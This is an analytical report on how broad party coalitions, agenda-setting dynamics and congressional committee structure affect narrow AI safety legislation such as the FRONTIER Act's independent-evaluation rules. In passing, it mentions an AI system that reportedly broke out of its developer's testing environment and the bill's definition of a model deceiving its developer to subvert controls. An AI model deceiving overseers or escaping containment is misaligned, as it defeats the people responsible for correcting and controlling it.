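# How broad political coalitions affect the pursuit of narrow technical AI policy goals

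## What counts as a broad coalition and a narrow technical goal

Legislatures make rules on many subjects that few voters think about, such as the capital that banks must hold or the fatigue limits of aircraft parts. The parties that pass those rules win office on other issues. The safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of these subjects. Can a party that won an election on prices, jobs and health care pass a law on how companies must test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time)? And do its members' other goals help such a law pass, or crowd it out?

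The United States came close to this situation in November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Little suggests that AI testing won them those seats. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). NBC's exit polls also ranked the economy first, with Democrats well ahead on that issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). The commentator Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026) judged that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but little else. Yet within days of the vote, Democrats were planning bills to require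 independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to a Reuters report (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026).

In this report, a *broad coalition* is a party, government or alliance whose members want many different things and cooperate across them. A *narrow technical goal* is a policy aim that binds few actors, needs expert knowledge to design, and gets close attention from few voters. Both definitions can be hard to apply, because people use the word "coalition" for at least four different things and it is not always obvious which AI proposals are narrow.

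### Four things called a coalition

A party is the most familiar broad coalition. Its members run under one label and tend to gain or lose together at the next election, so they have reason to do each other favours over many years, even when they disagree. The Democrats AsiaOne mentions include Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, who wants AI executives to testify under oath, and Zoe Lofgren, who talks of regulating AI "while also fostering innovation". Gregory Wawro, a political scientist interviewed in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), does not expect the party's senators to vote in lockstep.

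In a multi-party government, parties that competed in an election divide the ministries among themselves and agree on a programme. Germany is usually governed this way. The partners remain rivals, and any of them can threaten to leave. The United States has no real counterpart, since a president doesn't need a majority in Congress to stay in office.

An alliance of lobbying groups has expertise, endorsements and pressure but no votes in the legislature, and its members can come and go with each draft. Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group on technology policy, opposed a draft AI bill in June 2026 and endorsed the revised version in July. In the seven weeks between, the sponsors had sharpened the bill's auditing rules and narrowed its preemption (federal law displacing state law on the same subject), according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works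 on outside audits of AI developers, also had concerns about the June draft and came to support the revised version for much the same reasons, according to Capitol Releases.

The last kind of coalition is the majority that votes for one bill. It may last only an afternoon, and its members may come from opposing parties and don't have to agree on anything else.

The FRONTIER Act (the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), which Public Knowledge endorsed, shows why the distinction matters. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They are evenly split by party but make up only six of the House's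 435 members, and a bill needs 218 votes if every member votes. It is also unclear how much the Democratic Party as a whole cares about the bill. When Chuck Schumer, whom Reuters expected to become Senate majority leader, spoke about the coming year two days after the election, the AI-related priority that Reuters reported was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres. The bill's sponsors are bipartisan, but readers can infer almost nothing from that about how many other members would vote for it or how urgently they want it.

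An argument about one kind of coalition may also not hold for another. For example, the leaders of a majority party can deny a bill the time it needs to pass, which no alliance of lobbying groups can do.

### Three tests of a narrow technical goal

The definition has three tests: whether the measure binds few actors, whether its design needs experts, and whether few voters follow it. Five common AI policy proposals differ in which tests they meet.

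| Goal | Binds few actors? | Needs expert design? | Few voters follow it? | Narrow technical goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model evaluation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Until a bad incident | Yes, for now |
| Ban on superintelligence | At present | To enforce it, yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | No | Partly | No | No |
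| Data-centre electricity prices | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Independent evaluation is the clearest case of a narrow technical goal. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company would count as a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would count as "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with continuing access to their unredacted records. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said the bill covers a "handful" of companies.

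The need for experts is equally clear. The verifier must decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk". Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) ties that phrase to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Any legislator can have a view on the figure of 50, but it takes specialists to estimate whether a given model makes such an event materially more likely, and they may well disagree.

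The voter test is harder to apply, because voters can support AI regulation in general without paying attention to specific bills. Most US voters want the government to write new rules for AI, according to the October poll that AsiaOne cites, but this does not mean that many of them could name a testing bill or would punish a senator for weakening one.

Incident reporting gives much the same result, though it meets the third test less clearly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report events such as the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or a loss of control over a model. Drawing the line between a reportable event and an ordinary malfunction is dull, difficult work that attracts wide interest only after something goes wrong. Erin Houchin, another of the Republican sponsors, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment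 the same week the bill was introduced.

It is unclear whether a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, counts as a narrow technical goal. Few companies could attempt to build it today, but a ban would have to bind anyone who might attempt it later, and that group grows if training costs fall. Voters can understand the demand without technical knowledge, but enforcing it requires someone to decide which measurements show that a system is getting too close to superintelligence. The ban is perhaps best described as a popular demand that contains a narrow technical goal.

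Child-safety rules for chatbots fail the first test because they reach every company that offers a chatbot to the public, including small ones. They probably fail the third as well, because parents have an obvious reason to take an interest. They partly meet the second, since checking ages and recognising a user in danger require expertise. The FRONTIER Act treats child safety as a separate subject. It would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave state laws that protect minors in force.

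A goal can be technical without being narrow. Working out who should pay for a new power line is as technical as anything in AI policy, but voters follow electricity prices because they get a bill every month. Hashim counts more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres that passed in November 2026. Restricting data centres is not quite the same as capping prices, but the two complaints tend to occur together.

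All three tests are matters of degree, and they apply to the goal rather than to the bill that contains it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. Independent evaluation was as narrow a goal in the longer draft in June as it was in the FRONTIER Act in July.

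### What a law can do about alignment

Many people support frontier safety rules (legal duties on the developers of frontier models, meant to prevent severe harm) because they worry about alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers have partial methods for alignment, and no accepted test shows that a very capable model will behave as intended in every situation. A legislature could ban companies from releasing misaligned models, but inspectors would not know how to apply the ban, so it would cover either every model or none.

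A law can require procedures, pay for research, or demand evidence. The FRONTIER Act relies on procedures and evidence. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, secure their model weights and decide on deployment, comply with that framework, and undergo a yearly independent audit. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, though this would not by itself make the model safe. The suspension or restriction could last up to 45 days provisionally, or up to 90 days under a final order, which the Secretary could renew only after a new finding.

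The Act comes closest to alignment in its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Even then, the legal duty is only to report the incident. Liability law is less direct still. Trahan also plans a bill to clarify that companies are liable for harm their AI systems cause, which would give them a financial reason to fund the research but would not guarantee its success.

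Political success can therefore occur without technical success, and vice versa. A coalition might pass a testing law with every clause intact while alignment stays unsolved, and researchers might solve alignment without a law. The fair way to judge a coalition's effect on a goal is to check whether the legal rule kept its priority, precision and force on the way to enactment.

### The path of a bill

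In the United States a bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Introducing a bill is easy, and by mid-September 2026 members had introduced dozens on AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bill then goes to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, amend it, send it on or leave it alone. Most bills get no further. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on the day the bill was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September the bill had not advanced.

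A bill that leaves committee needs a vote of the full chamber. Phillips (2026) explains in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* that a majority is enough in the House, and a united majority party can pass more or less what it likes. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and for most legislation it takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome this. Greene notes that nominations and budget measures need only a simple majority. A simple majority could also effectively override the 60-vote rule, though Democrats disagree about whether to do so.

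Both chambers then have to pass the same text, which can take a long time even when a bill faces little vocal opposition. The Senate passed Richard Durbin's bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue on 13 January 2026. In August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

Finally, the president can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If a party has 56 senators and they all vote together, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster but eleven to override a veto. Any bill that has not become law when a Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

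A parliamentary system such as Britain's joins together what the American system separates. The government holds office because it commands a majority in the House of Commons, so the people who draft a bill usually have the votes to pass it, and they control most of the timetable too. The House of Lords can amend and delay a bill but can seldom stop one, and royal assent is a formality. The bargaining happens earlier, inside the governing party or between the partners in a multi-party government, often before the public sees a text. For a narrow technical goal this cuts both ways. If ministers want the rule, it faces far fewer obstacles than it would in Washington. If they don't, its supporters have few other places to take it. (The European Union fits neither pattern. There the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must normally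 both agree to them.)

### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate. Donald Trump, a Republican who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, was to remain president throughout the new Congress. Several federal bills were competing, including the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws, but there was no comprehensive federal one. Hashim expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, but according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, any AI legislation was unlikely to pass while Trump is in the White House.

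## How political scientists measure a divided agenda

The AI bills now before Congress compete with thousands of others for the same hearings and floor time. Most will fail without anyone voting against them, because nobody with the power to advance them will find the time. So a coalition can favour a frontier safety rule, meet little opposition, and still fail to get it passed.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, give a rough base rate for how often AI bills become law. Their paper is mainly about whether language models can predict policy outcomes, but as a check on their data they scanned the official status records of 82,967 federal bills, from the 114th Congress, which first met in January 2015, to the 119th, which is still sitting. The titles of 558 bills matched their search for AI, and 14 of those bills (2.5 per cent) had become law.

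The figure needs some care. Bills still pending in the current Congress count as failures, though a few may yet pass. A House bill and its Senate twin count as two bills, and so does a bill that its sponsor reintroduces two years later, even though only one version has to become law. Searching by title also misses AI provisions inside bills on other subjects, such as the yearly defence bill. The chance that a given AI proposal eventually becomes law in some form is therefore probably higher than 2.5 per cent. Le and colleagues give no rate for all 82,967 bills, so their numbers can't tell us whether AI bills do worse than the rest. (Their paper also contains a set of 99 bills, of which 38 passed. The researchers picked those from 173 proposals in several jurisdictions, so 38 per cent isn't a base rate for anything.)

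A starting guess of 2.5 per cent is reasonable for a federal AI bill if we know nothing else about it. It is less reasonable for the FRONTIER Act, because that bill has sponsors from both parties and AI is a far more prominent subject than it was in 2015.

### Long silences and sudden bursts

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner trace this kind of neglect to the limits of attention. Governments receive far more information about problems than they can act on. They ignore most of it or adjust old policies slightly, then respond suddenly to a few problems. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this disproportionate information processing. It produces long periods of little policy change interrupted by occasional large changes, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium.

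Besides attention, the account depends on friction, which is everything that makes it hard for an institution to turn a demand into a decision. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) lists four sources of friction: noticing that there is something to decide, finding the relevant information, getting the necessary people to agree, and carrying out what they agreed. Friction increases as a proposal advances. It is easier to get an issue discussed than to get a hearing on a bill, easier to get a hearing than a vote, and easier to get a bill through one chamber than to get it enacted. Moderate pressure for change is usually too weak to overcome this friction, so nothing happens and the pressure builds until it breaks through and produces a large change.

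Their main example is Social Security, the US public pension programme. Congress amended it heavily in 1939 and then made only two very minor adjustments before 1950, even though Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform and committees held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 and 17 in 1943, during the war. In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and brought many more people into the system. Real spending grew by 25 per cent in the next fiscal year and 37 per cent in the one after. Inattention doesn't explain the whole delay, since Republicans also had substantive objections to expanding the programme. Still, the reform took eleven years despite being popular and having a president's backing, and a testing rule for a handful of AI companies starts with much less support.

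Jones and colleagues also looked at 305,486 observations in 15 data sets, mostly on American politics, covering budgets, statutes, executive orders, congressional hearings, news coverage and elections. If governments reacted to problems in proportion to their severity, the changes from year to year should roughly follow a bell curve, because thousands of unrelated problems get better or worse at any time and mostly cancel out. The data had more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would. Statisticians measure this shape by its kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with a tall peak and heavy tails. Kurtosis was generally higher for institutions where decisions were harder to reach.

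In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in Belgium and Denmark, so it doesn't seem peculiar to the American constitution, whose framers wanted lawmaking to be hard. In all three countries, changes became more abrupt at later stages of policymaking, and the countries were more alike than one would expect from their constitutions. A parliamentary government faces fewer obstacles to passing laws than an American majority party does, but its ministers also have limited attention.

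Friction also helps explain why politicians can talk about a subject for years without legislating on it. *Dynamic Agenda Representation in Comparative Perspective* (Bevan and Jennings, 2013) compared public priorities with government agendas in six countries and found that governments respond to the public more in executive speeches than in legislation. A minister's speech on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that a bill will follow.

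Bursts probably have causes other than built-up pressure. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, studied parliamentary questions and media coverage in Belgium in the 1990s and found that imitation contributed independently, as politicians and journalists took up issues because others had. If this carries over to AI, a single bad incident could set off many hearings even if concern had not been building for long. Neither mechanism lets anyone predict when a burst will happen. The researchers compare policy change to earthquakes, and seismologists can describe how often large ones occur but can't predict the next one.

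For supporters of a narrow technical goal, the average year is a poor guide to the year when Congress acts. A testing bill may sit untouched through several Congresses and then move within weeks.

### Counting the issues on an agenda

The effective number of issues measures how widely an actor spreads its attention, which makes it useful for comparing agendas. It gives more weight to issues that get more attention. Simply counting subjects doesn't work well, because a manifesto would score ten if it had forty pages on the economy and one sentence on each of nine other subjects.

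The simpler of two common versions squares each issue's share of attention, adds up the squares, and divides 1 by the total. If an agenda has four issues with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They add up to 0.30, and 1/0.30 is about 3.3. Attention is therefore about as concentrated as it would be if 3.3 issues shared it equally.

The political scientist Zachary Greene (2015), in *Competing on the issues*, measures party manifestos with what he calls the Effective Number of Manifesto Issues, and he uses the other version. It starts from Shannon's H, a measure of spread that comes from information theory:

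H = −Σ p ln(p)

Here p is each issue's share, and the effective number is e raised to the power H. For the four-issue agenda, H is about 1.28 and the effective number is about 3.6. The Shannon and squared-share formulas are easy to mix up because the standard software offers both. The documentation for manifestoR's *Issue Attention Diversity* function, which reproduces Greene's measure, lists Shannon's H as the default and squared shares as an option. The source code shows that the default takes the exponential of H.

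The choice matters most for small issues. Squaring a share of 0.02 gives 0.0004, which barely changes any total. *How Many Parties*, a paper on counting political parties, objects to the squared version because it is insensitive to rare categories, such as small parties.

Suppose AI testing gets 2 per cent of a legislature's attention, taken from the fourth issue's share, and two new issues then take 10 per cent each.

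| Agenda | Share for AI testing | Inverse sum of squares | Exponential of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four issues: 40, 30, 20 and 10% | – | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Testing split off from the fourth: 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2% | 2% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two new issues arrive; every old issue gives up a fifth | 1.6% | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Two new issues arrive; the two largest give up nothing | 0.67% | 3.6 | 4.5 |

If every old issue shrinks in proportion, testing loses a fifth of its share. If the two largest issues keep their shares, the whole reduction falls on the other three and testing loses two-thirds. Yet by either formula, the second agenda is less broad than the first, even though testing does worse on it. The effective number describes the agenda as a whole and can't show what happens to any single issue. A small issue's share depends more on which other issues can keep theirs.

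The table also shows only shares. If the session grew by a quarter when the two new issues were added, 1.6 per cent of the longer session would be as many hours as 2 per cent of the old one.

### Governing parties and breadth

*Competing on the issues* covers 1,662 manifestos from 24 OECD countries between 1951 and 2010, and finds that government parties have a higher effective number of issues than opposition parties. However, governments that expect voters to reward them for the economy narrow their appeals, as opposition parties do. They talk about the economy, while governments with bad economic news have reasons to talk about many other things.

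In *Diverse parties, diverse agendas*, Greene and O'Brien (2016) studied female politicians' role in forming party platforms and found that more diverse parliamentary parties address more issues. This gives some support to the assumption that broad coalitions have broad agendas, although a party's members can be diverse without wanting different policies.

Zachary Greene later asked whether broader manifestos win parties more votes. He used 1,854 observations of 274 parties in 327 elections across 25 OECD countries, and sorted manifesto statements into 42 issue categories. The effective number of issues averaged 16.6 per manifesto. It ranged from 1.7 for Shas, an ultra-Orthodox Israeli party, in 1999 to 31.5 for the French Gaullists in 1962. His model compared each party with itself over time and controlled for its previous vote, economic growth and shifts towards the political centre.

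For parties in government, an increase of 5.9 in the effective number (one standard deviation) was associated with a loss of about 0.66 percentage points of the vote. For opposition parties, the estimate was positive, but he couldn't distinguish it from zero. His explanation is that voters already hear a great deal about what a government is doing, so they are less likely to notice the message of a campaign that stresses many things.

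The effect is small, if it exists. In the model with all parties, the estimate for governing parties differed from zero only at the looser 10 per cent significance level, although the result survived many changes of method. A government that expects to lose may also broaden its manifesto in desperation, which would produce the same correlation. Greene tried to rule this out with further models, and the finding held. A more serious worry is that a second measure of breadth, built from expert surveys, had a correlation of just 0.08 with the first, so there is little overlap in which parties the two measures classify as broad.

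If the effect is real, it gives leaders in office a mild reason to trim their message before an election, and an issue that few voters follow is an obvious one to cut. But dropping AI testing from a manifesto doesn't stop a party from legislating on it. Both of Greene's studies measure what parties write for voters, not how they use legislative time. His division between government and opposition is also hard to apply to Washington in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress but not the executive branch.

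### The subjects that come first

Speeches by people already in office are a slightly closer measure of how they use their time. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues studied the yearly speeches in which governments set out their plans, such as the US State of the Union address and the British monarch's speech to Parliament, in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas* (2011). They sorted about 50,000 statements from six countries into 19 topics, mostly covering the 1940s or 1950s to the mid-2000s. They then calculated H for each speech and tested how it changed when a topic got more attention.

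Agendas were narrower when they gave more attention to international affairs, the economy, defence and the running of government itself. The effect was largest for international affairs. A speech with half its statements on that topic would have an H about 0.52 lower than a speech with none, on a scale from 0 to 2.94. Jennings and colleagues conclude that these core functions crowd out what they call selective issues, which governments can take up or leave alone. They had expected law and order to behave like a core function, but it didn't.

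Most other topics, including health, education and the environment, got more attention when the agenda was broad. The association was strongest for the category that combines space, science, technology and communications, which would presumably include most statements about AI testing. So, at least for executives, a broad agenda may help technical topics get attention, which is partly the reverse of the usual worry about breadth. Speeches with few subjects tend to be about war or the economy, and technology gets a few sentences in years when neither is pressing.

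Some of this is arithmetic, because giving more attention to a topic that is already large makes the shares less equal, and giving more to a tiny one makes them more equal. H would therefore move in these directions even if no topic ever displaced another. Jennings and colleagues argue that the size of the core topics isn't the whole explanation, but the coefficients alone aren't enough to show this. The defence result also disappears without the American data. The numbers for technology are based on very few statements. The British speeches averaged about 73, so a topic with 2 per cent of the agenda would get one or two.

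The study found no systematic difference in breadth between left-wing and right-wing governments. *Comparing Government Agendas* (Mortensen, Green-Pedersen and colleagues, 2011) also examined whether elections change what executives talk about, and found that they hardly did in Denmark and the Netherlands and did only to a limited extent in Britain. Both left-wing and right-wing governments mostly took up the problems that came with governing. The parallel with the Democrats' new majority is loose because these findings concern executives and the majority is in a legislature. But the economy was the main concern of the voters who elected that majority, and will take up much of its time whatever its members think of AI.

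A technical goal can sometimes move into the protected group. If a government treats the theft of model weights as a defence matter, the subject competes as defence, and the other small issues lose space on the agenda instead.

### A small share of a large agenda

A party with a broad agenda does not necessarily neglect a narrow goal, because the work it does on that goal depends on its total capacity as well as the share of attention it gives. Suppose a party has 220 legislators who spend, on average, 2 per cent of their working time on AI testing. Their combined work equals that of 4.4 full-time legislators. A party with three members who work only on AI testing supplies the equivalent of three. If two new issues arrive and the large party's share falls to 1.6 per cent, as in the third row of the table, it still supplies about 3.5. The small party is well ahead, by 3 to about 1.5, only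 if the large party's share falls to 0.67 per cent, as in the last row.

Size affects votes as well as hours. In the US House, a group of 220 members can pass a bill that a group of three can't, and most of the 220 don't have to learn much about AI. Jennings and colleagues describe how political systems handle hundreds of issues in parallel, in places like bureaucracies and legislative hearings, while the people at the top deal with a few issues one at a time. A large party can let half a dozen members specialise in testing while their colleagues work on housing, and the rest need only vote. The six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have already done much of that specialised work.

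The bottleneck is at the leadership level, where time is harder to divide. Committees filter out most bills before leaders have to choose, but more usually survive than the calendar can hold. Suppose leaders have room for 50 bills in a session and allot the places by priority. An issue with 2 per cent of their attention gets exactly one place. An issue with 1.6 per cent gets 0.8 of a place, which leaders have to round up to one bill or down to none. If they round down, even a party with plenty of expertise on testing passes nothing on it that session.

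## Who decides what a legislature works on

A few people decide which of a party's many concerns a legislature works on. In the US Senate, the most important of them is the majority leader, who decides which bills the full chamber debates and when. This power rests mainly on the custom that the presiding officer calls on the leader before any other senator, which lets the leader propose what the Senate does next. In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee control the schedule more tightly.

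Floor time is especially scarce in the Senate, where ending debate on a contested bill can take several days even when there are enough votes to do so.

Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote in committee. Most bills never get past this stage, so the chairs' choices usually matter more than the leader's. Parties tend to pick chairs by length of service on the committee, so whether the relevant chair cares about AI is partly luck.

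Neither leaders nor chairs can read every bill, so they rely on staff. Committee lawyers draft changes, ask agencies and companies what they think, and warn the chair about who will object. The leader's aides call senators' offices to count votes. Staff estimates of a bill's chances are partly self-fulfilling. If staff think a bill can't pass, it gets no hearing, and without a hearing it is unlikely to gain the supporters who would have changed their minds. Staff judgement probably matters most on technical bills, since few senators have their own view of what a good model evaluation involves.

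Leaders also influence who sits on which committee. When Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen competed to become majority leader in November 2026, both courted new senators by discussing committee assignments, leadership posts and investigations (Touchberry, 2026, *Schumer and Van Hollen court the freshman vote*).

### One technology, fifteen committees

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects its chamber assigns to it for considering bills. When a member introduces a bill, the chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, reads it and in effect decides which committee gets it. The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. The House can send a bill to several committees, as it did with the FRONTIER Act.

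Committee jurisdictions mostly follow government departments and industries, and AI is a technique that nearly all of them use. *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) is published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The May 2026 version of its committee guide lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees that handle some part of AI policy. The two chambers divide the subject differently.

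| Part of AI policy | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, through the standards agency NIST | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls on chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Copyright | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Energy supply | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce |

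Even frontier safety is split among several committees. Future of Life Institute credits Senate Commerce with advancing bills to give a federal AI testing institute a basis in statute. It credits Homeland Security with a bill to make developers guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and Judiciary with a framework for licensing advanced AI. The wording of a bill therefore helps determine which committee controls it. A bill for the Commerce Department to set testing standards will probably go to Commerce, while one that presents testing as a defence against terrorism may go to Homeland Security.

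When several committees share jurisdiction over AI, supporters of a bill can take it to more than one of them. However, each chair can also assume that another will act, and a bill that covers the whole subject intrudes on several committees' jurisdictions.

Biotechnology is probably the closest precedent for AI, and the political scientist Adam Sheingate used it to study how committee jurisdictions shape what Congress pays attention to. Genetic engineering, like AI, was one technique with uses in medicine, farming and industry, and each of those fields had its own congressional committees. Congress never passed one overall law to regulate it. In 1986 the Reagan administration divided regulation among the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency, which mostly applied statutes older than the technology.

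Although Congress did little about genetic engineering, existing statutes covered much of the risk, because a drug made by engineered bacteria still needed approval as a drug. No federal agency has a comparable duty to approve frontier AI models before release. If Congress divides AI among its committees and then passes nothing, existing law will cover much less of the risk.

Fragmentation also affects which outside groups get help. *Interest Representation as a Clash of Unequal Allies* (Parrott, 2016) examined how well House committees represented different interests in finance, health care and energy. Interests whose policy agenda closely matched one committee's jurisdiction were more likely to have allies on their key committees than interests whose agenda was split across many. The suggested explanation is that legislators who share a group's goals ask for seats on the committees that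 matter to it, and they know which seat to request when there is one obvious committee.

This gives an AI safety group a reason to keep its agenda narrow. A group that works on testing, chip exports and model licensing has to deal with at least three Senate committees, and a sympathetic new senator can't join all of them. It would have one main committee to persuade if it sought only independent testing through the Commerce Department.

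Parrott also found that interests did better when they had a presence in more congressional districts and more leverage over local jobs and investment. This puts AI safety researchers at a disadvantage, because they work in a few cities, whereas a company that builds data centres can bring money to dozens of districts. But the dissertation measured committee representation largely by how present an interest was in members' districts. That measure suits farmers and hospitals better than groups whose influence comes from expertise or donations, so the finding about jurisdiction may not apply as strongly to AI.

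### The Senate's attempts since 2023

In 2023 Schumer, then Senate majority leader, tried to work around the problem of jurisdiction without removing it. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They reasoned that AI did not fit neatly into any one committee's remit, and they meant the group to complement the committees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, Schumer expected each committee to work out how AI affected its own subjects.

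After three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. More than 150 experts took part, and the public and press could not attend. One forum covered safeguards against AI risks, another covered national security, and the rest covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The first, on 13 September, had 31 invited speakers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. About half came from technology companies, and three led trade unions. According to SecurityWeek, Schumer asked the room whether government should have a role in overseeing AI and reported that everyone raised a hand. The unanimous answer meant little because the question committed nobody to a specific policy.

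The four senators published their policy roadmap in May 2024. The Washington Times (2024) noted that it was meant to guide committees and contained no specific legislation. The roadmap was more specific about funding than about testing. The senators asked the Appropriations Committee and the executive branch for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. They encouraged "the relevant committees" to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require evaluation before a model's release, but did not name the committees or set a deadline. Recommendations on innovation fill about four pages, and those on safeguarding against AI risks fill less than two.

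In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who had objected to closed meetings in June 2023, blame the format. They complain that the roadmap had little on guardrails and mentioned data centres once. They add that bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals.

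Critics are right that the Senate working group's roadmap gave little space to guardrails, although it did endorse a strong federal privacy law and ask for work on commercial auditing standards. Their argument about secrecy is harder to assess. Public hearings might have built support, but 2024 was a presidential election year and Republicans controlled the House. The roadmap also didn't make anyone responsible for each task, which seems at least as good an explanation for the lack of progress. The working group could persuade senators that testing mattered, but it couldn't schedule a committee vote on it, and it gave no chair a reason to go first.

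By September 2026, senators were again negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and the talks had stalled again. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a text before the election. On the same day, 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a select committee on AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular purpose, often for a limited time. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed one earlier that month, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction.

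The November election turned the proposal into an issue in the contest for majority leader. Van Hollen entered the race on 12 November. A week later he told reporters that the Senate moves "like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he promised mandatory safeguards and a change in procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not stall indefinitely.

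On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, asking the next leader to deliver on three priorities: affordability, accountability and AI safety (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a plan for AI regulation from the first day and suggested that the Senate consider a select committee.

Hickenlooper's letter is a small example of a broad agenda that includes a narrow goal. Besides AI safety, he raised at least seven matters: the cost of living (including household energy bills), accountability, entry-level jobs, farmers' water, concentrated wealth, competition and open-source development. Independent evaluation gets one clause in a letter of nearly 500 words, where he asks for policies to "support a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". The request is mild enough that a senator could satisfy it with a grant programme.

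But evaluation was the first policy Hickenlooper listed for the day-one plan, and Van Hollen's reply went from supporting it to making it mandatory. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he proposed to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Like Hickenlooper, he included it among other aims, such as cheaper electricity, tighter export controls, limits on the market power of online platforms, and workplace protections. This is only an exchange of letters during a leadership campaign, when promises are easy to make, but it shows that a demand can get stronger even as part of a broad agenda.

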